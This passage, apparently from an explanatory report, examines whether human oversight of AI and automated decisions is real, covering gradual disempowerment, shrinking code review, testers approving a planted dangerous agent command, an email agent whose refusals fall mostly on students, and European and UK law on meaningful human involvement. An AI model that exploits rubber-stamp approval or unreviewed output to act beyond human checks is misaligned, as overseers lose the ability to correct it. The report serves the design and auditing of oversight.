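The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. Institutions that people built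 earlier may therefore survive when the state needs its citizens' money less.

People can gradually lose control without anyone intending it. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked, while firms and states that insist on close human oversight lose to faster competitors. Intervening can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

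A government that wanted to withhold benefits from entitled people would currently need the benefits office's caseworkers to carry out the policy. Some might refuse or apply it leniently, whereas software would apply it to everyone. But human staff can be a weak safeguard. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials enforced harsh recovery rules for years. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states staffed by people have committed terrible abuses, but argue that these states still depended on people, which left people some influence and meant that a state would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs.

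In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. He says they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, political conflict and changing attitudes. He cites the historian Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people may or may not walk through. Jedlička adds that the mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke social upheaval before the technology arrives.

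The criticism is fair in that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, though they do consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They doubt that people would succeed, because those who resist would lose out to competitors who do not. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but does not show that it would work. Resistance helped end Poland's profiling scheme, but Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still staffed the courts and watchdogs involved, and that their own concern is a time when such bodies also rely on AI.

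They propose tracking the decline with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These would measure how much work people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A company that lets software make 90% of its purchasing decisions might be able to reverse that within a week, while one that automates only 20% might have nobody left who knows how to do the work. These measures would be more informative alongside tests like those for the benefits office.

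### Haven't bureaucracies and markets always done this?

Long before computers existed, bureaucracies and markets produced results that no individual chose. Crozier defined a bureaucracy as an organisation that cannot flexibly correct its own errors. He studied a clerical agency in Paris with poor working conditions and low morale. When work piled up, the agency could only enforce its rules more strictly, which lowered morale further. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues could say that AI adds nothing new, and that people have learned to live with such systems through elections, unions, regulation and courts.

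Kulveit and colleagues accept much of the history. They cite Leggett's argument that corporations already pursue profit at the expense of human welfare wherever the law is weak. The difference they see is that corporations have always needed workers and customers, but might need far fewer with capable enough AI.

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) identify a different change, which does not depend on AI replacing anyone. They argue that algorithms categorise people, as bureaucracies do, and adjust themselves, as markets do. People who know how an institution has classified them can dispute the category or organise against it, and officials may then revise it. Machine-learning systems instead classify people without their knowledge and reclassify them based on how they react.

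American lending is the main example. Until the 1970s, lenders openly used characteristics such as race, gender and marital status, or refused to lend in poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone could see the excluded areas on a map. After the law banned these practices, lenders turned to individual credit scores, which were harder for people to challenge as a group. Some lenders now use machine learning on weak signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone, and it is difficult to campaign on behalf of a group defined that way.

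Farrell and Fourcade add that hierarchy has become less visible but still exists, because companies choose what their algorithms maximise. The comparison with bureaucracies and markets weakens the claim that AI creates an entirely new kind of institution, but past success in correcting bureaucracies gives little reassurance about algorithms if it depended on people seeing how they had been classified. The benefits office could count how many applicants learn why the software flagged them, and how often their complaints change a rule as well as an individual decision. If 300 people complain in a year and the office corrects 60 files but no rules, its review procedure helps individuals but does not correct the process.

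### More work than people can review

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make close oversight of AI too slow. A study by He and colleagues measured something similar at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

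The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

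Applying these percentages to every 100 changes the company handled before gives a rough idea of what happened to the reviewers' work:

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than ever, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. A manager who looked only at the number of human reviews would think oversight had improved. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the change in review.

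Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many fixes. These measures are coarse, though, and would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain later. Much of the earlier review may also have been unnecessary. The company was keen on AI, it did not assign the tools at random, and the estimated gain shrinks to about 1.5 times under stricter comparisons. The study is good evidence that output can outgrow human review, but not that the company lost control. Its managers could presumably have required more human review and accepted slower work.

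The pattern elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents explain at most part of the difference.

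### Many steps between human checks

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps, so a person can check each step, the plan or only the result. People who check each step can soon start approving out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most single actions are probably harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with, so these figures do not prove that people approve actions without reading them.

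An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, and those who reached 50 requests may have been approving them fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, a benefits office should not assume that a caseworker who approves hundreds of small steps a day is reading them.

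Users are also leaving agents alone for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising it more selectively, and perhaps better, than users who approve every step. These figures also come from Anthropic and concern its own customers.

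Even careful checking of every decision can miss a problem that appears only when the decisions are viewed together. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who has an agent manage her correspondence. The agent declines meetings for good reasons, because a slot is taken or a topic seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. She could defend each refusal, but she considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern. The agent has tracked her proximal reasons for each refusal but not her distal one, the commitment to her students.

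The same could happen if the benefits office used an agent to ask applicants for missing documents and to propose closing the file of anyone who did not reply within 14 days. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 applicants have no internet access and must reply by post. The agent proposes closing 60 files, 40 of them from this group, and a caseworker approves every closure after checking that the deadline has passed. The office has closed 40% of the postal applicants' files and about 2% of the others. It has failed people it exists to pay, even though the agent and the caseworker both followed the rule.

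Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible write down four things before the agent starts: its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, that person looks for patterns in the agent's actions and revises the instructions. The benefits office might tell its agent to hand over any file from a postal applicant who has not replied. Checks are still needed during the work, at the points set by the instructions.

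This works only if people can understand the records and revise the instructions quickly enough. A million written justifications are useless if nobody can read them, and reviewers learn little from an inspection if the last correction has not yet taken effect. Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of a high-risk system that cannot meet these conditions. They also hold that the person responsible owes an explanation for harm within their role, even if they did nothing wrong.

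They acknowledge that their approach could create an illusion of control. An office could produce detailed instructions and regular inspection reports without changing anything the agent does. An auditor could test for this by picking a problem from an old report and checking whether the agent still causes it.

Their account covers a single person who supervises agents and leaves out institutions that do. The research leader knows her own priorities, or can discover them when she sees the pattern. In the benefits case, the legislature, managers and caseworkers may have different priorities, and the person who notices the closed files may have no authority to change the agent's instructions. If a caseworker reported the pattern in March and the correction took effect in June, the office would close about 120 more postal applicants' files in the meantime, and a person would approve each closure.

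## What do law and regulators count as real human involvement?

A caseworker approved every decision to close a postal applicant's file, but a court might still decide that no person was really involved. European data-protection law bans some fully automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Courts and regulators have had to decide when that person's presence is more than a formality.

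### The prohibition in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

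A decision therefore falls outside the prohibition if a caseworker plays a real part in making it before it takes effect. If she only reviews it afterwards, at an applicant's request, the decision is still automated, and the office still needs a law, a contract or consent to justify it.

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities last revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an office just pays somebody to click "approve". According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

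In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It also stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would make automation easier to justify, but the proposal kept the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide what counts as human involvement.

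### A score that decides

The CJEU's judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

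The CJEU rejected this argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Otherwise, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it would not have made a decision, and the lender generally would not know how the score worked.

The CJEU had little evidence for that role. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relied on the German court's statement that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores and that a low score almost always leads to refusal. This is normal, since the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts. But a high refusal rate, like a low override rate, does not show that lenders defer to the score.

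The benefits office's caseworkers investigate 194 of 200 flagged files, so a court that reasoned the same way could conclude that the flag determined who was investigated. The court might be wrong if the caseworkers judge independently, but that error is tolerable in a law meant to protect applicants, because the office can produce evidence of how its staff work and an applicant cannot. The CJEU did not say what percentage would be enough. The flag would also have to affect people significantly, as it would if it stopped a payment, but probably not if it only led to a letter asking for a missing payslip.

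### Two reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what reviewers did when it ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases that a group of London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber said it closed an account only after two members of a specialist team had examined the facts and agreed.

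De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court relied on Uber's explanation to find that there had been meaningful human intervention. The appeal court wanted evidence, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that for three of the drivers Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision. The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that its Krakow team's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding what to do.

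The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview is better evidence of human involvement than a written protocol because it shows that someone did something in that particular case. It is still indirect evidence, since an employee can listen to a driver and then do what the software suggested. Two analysts might also decide a case carefully from the trip records without calling anyone. A court that gives too much weight to interviews may encourage companies to hold them for show.

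The court also rejected the fourth driver's request for information about the logic of the decision, because it held that the GDPR gives a right to this information only for fully automated decisions. Where the right applied, the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the approximate weight of each, and they could not cite trade secrets to withhold everything. Metikoš criticises this restriction of the right, since an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data-protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

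Because of this limit, if the benefits office's caseworkers start reading the files properly, applicants may lose their right under the GDPR to learn how the flag works, even though it still determines whose file comes under suspicion. National rules on giving reasons for official decisions may fill some of this gap.

### Acting first and reviewing later

Uber received a much larger penalty for its automated decisions in 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the French regulator received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, says the case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected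 fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours. The authority also found that a computer sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

Uber plans to appeal. It says it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that in 2021 it removed only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. Even if this is true, some drivers lost access to work before anyone had reviewed their case. If a reviewer restores an account after two days, the driver has still lost two days' income. The Dutch childcare benefits scheme also harmed people before anyone had reviewed their cases.

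An inspector can check whether a person looked at a case before a payment stopped by comparing when the payment stopped with when somebody first opened the file. If the office stopped 40 payments in a month and caseworkers had opened only 5 of those files beforehand, software alone stopped the other 35, however careful the later reviews were.

The Dutch authority had applied the same principle to public bodies two years earlier. Its advice on risk selection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) considered the tools that the tax administration, the benefits agency and customs use to choose whom to check. According to a parliamentary paper (Tweede Kamer, 2025), an agency needs no specific law for such a tool if it uses the results only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and if any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention. The agency must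 also investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically.

The benefits office could therefore let its model pick the 200 files, but a caseworker had to assess a case before the office could withhold anyone's money. The rule depends on enquiries being fairly harmless, and Rotterdam's home visits showed that they sometimes do harm. A caseworker also cannot correct a biased selection by judging each selected file fairly, because she does not see the people the model did not select. That makes the requirement to check for discrimination at least as important as the human review.

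The authority has since published more general guidance, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes as practical tools for organisations that use algorithms to assess, for example, loan or job applications. The authority first consulted public bodies, companies, foundations and academics. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) notes that some of them suggested further questions for organisations to consider when they set up human intervention. Such questions help an office design its procedure, but an inspector checking it later also needs to know what evidence would answer them.

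### Twelve assumptions to check

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology, seven how people and technology interact, and three how people behave. The table pairs each assumption with a check an inspector could make. The checks are suggestions and do not come from the EDPS.

| Mistaken assumption | What an inspector could check |
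|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | Which kinds of applicant were missing from its tests |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Whether it has a rule for this, and how many cases it handed over last month |
| Its output does not influence human judgement | Decisions on similar files with the flag withheld |
| A process with a human supervisor is not automated | What happens to an applicant before anyone opens the file |
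| Reviewers have the authority to decide | How managers responded to past overrides |
| People and software together do better | Error rates for each alone and for both together |
| Reviewers have the means to override | How many steps and minutes an override takes, compared with agreeing |
| Explanations improve oversight | Whether staff who see explanations catch more planted errors |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Accuracy tests from before the launch |
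| Reviewers know what to do | Whether different caseworkers describe the instructions in the same way |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Time available for each file |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Targets, bonuses and reasons for promotion |

Explanations, which offices often add to help reviewers, show why these checks are necessary. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An inspector who gives approval simply because the screen displays reasons could therefore be approving something that makes oversight worse.

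Intentions are the hardest item to inspect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and the EDPS says they had, in theory, enough power and understanding to override the system. Many did not review them properly, partly because management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Inspectors could have found this problem by reading the targets, but not by examining only the software and the staff's legal powers.

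The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, and others from software that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Giving such reviewers more authority would not have made the results fairer.

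The EDPS does not present its paper as a legal interpretation, so an office that fails several of these checks has not necessarily broken the law.

### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of a system as well as its use. Article 14 requires providers, the companies or public bodies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are entitled to essential benefits, so the benefits office's model would probably qualify. The people who oversee such a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

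- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

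These provisions closely match three of the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS takes from research by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, and the freedom to override. Article 14 does not mention the fourth, that the overseer has suitable intentions, so an agency could meet every item in the list and still set targets like those of Robodebt.

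The Act generally does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, whereas Article 22 applies to both learned models and fixed formulas. The points-based Polish profile might therefore have fallen outside the Act.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, but a 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an applicant who objects to the benefits office's flags has to rely mainly on data-protection, equality and administrative law.

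### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

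The UK's wording on human involvement resembles the European guidelines, but whether a person was involved makes less legal difference in the UK. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally permits them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

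A British office that wants to automate routine payments therefore has less reason to pretend that a caseworker makes the decisions. That is an advantage, because a token reviewer costs money and can take the blame for the software's mistakes. But applicants depend more on complaining afterwards, which may be hard for people who have just lost their income. An office can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved, so a British court may face the same questions about evidence as the court in Amsterdam.

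### A power to intervene, or proof that it works

The rules differ in how much an organisation has to show.

| Rule | What the person must do or be able to do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, review on request | Intervene after an automated decision | That applicants can reach such a person |
| Article 22, as applied to Uber | Take a real part before the decision | That somebody did so in the case at hand |
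| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved | That the involvement was real, considering the role of profiling |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, override and stop the system | That the design and staffing make effective oversight possible |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | Have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes | That decisions improve |

Only the EDPS defines effective oversight by its results. A reviewer could satisfy the binding rules by taking a real part in every decision, even while making most of them worse, as many of the bail judges did. The AI Act comes closest to requiring results, because the word "effectively" would mean little if overseers never noticed an error. Providers must also assess and document the oversight measures their systems need. But Article 14 does not specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

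There are good reasons for a law to require only that reviewers have real power to intervene. An office can find out in advance whether it complies, and an applicant can benefit from being heard even if the outcome stays the same. Proving that reviewers catch mistakes can also be expensive. Suppose a regulator required them to catch at least half of the software's mistakes, and an office tested this with 20 planted errors. If reviewers caught 12, or 60%, their true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. A large agency could run the larger test, but a small municipality would struggle to.

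The argument for requiring proof is that organisations can easily describe a power that nobody uses, as the Uber and Robodebt cases suggest. The GDPR already requires organisations to show that they comply with its basic principles, so expecting them to show that their reviewers do something useful would not be a big change.

The stronger requirement seems right for large agencies whose decisions can take away someone's income, because they have enough cases to test and their mistakes do the most harm. A small office could offer more modest evidence, such as ten recent files in which a caseworker questioned the flag, contacted the applicant and changed the outcome. An office with very accurate software might have few such files, in which case the inspector would have to test its caseworkers with some deliberately wrong recommendations.
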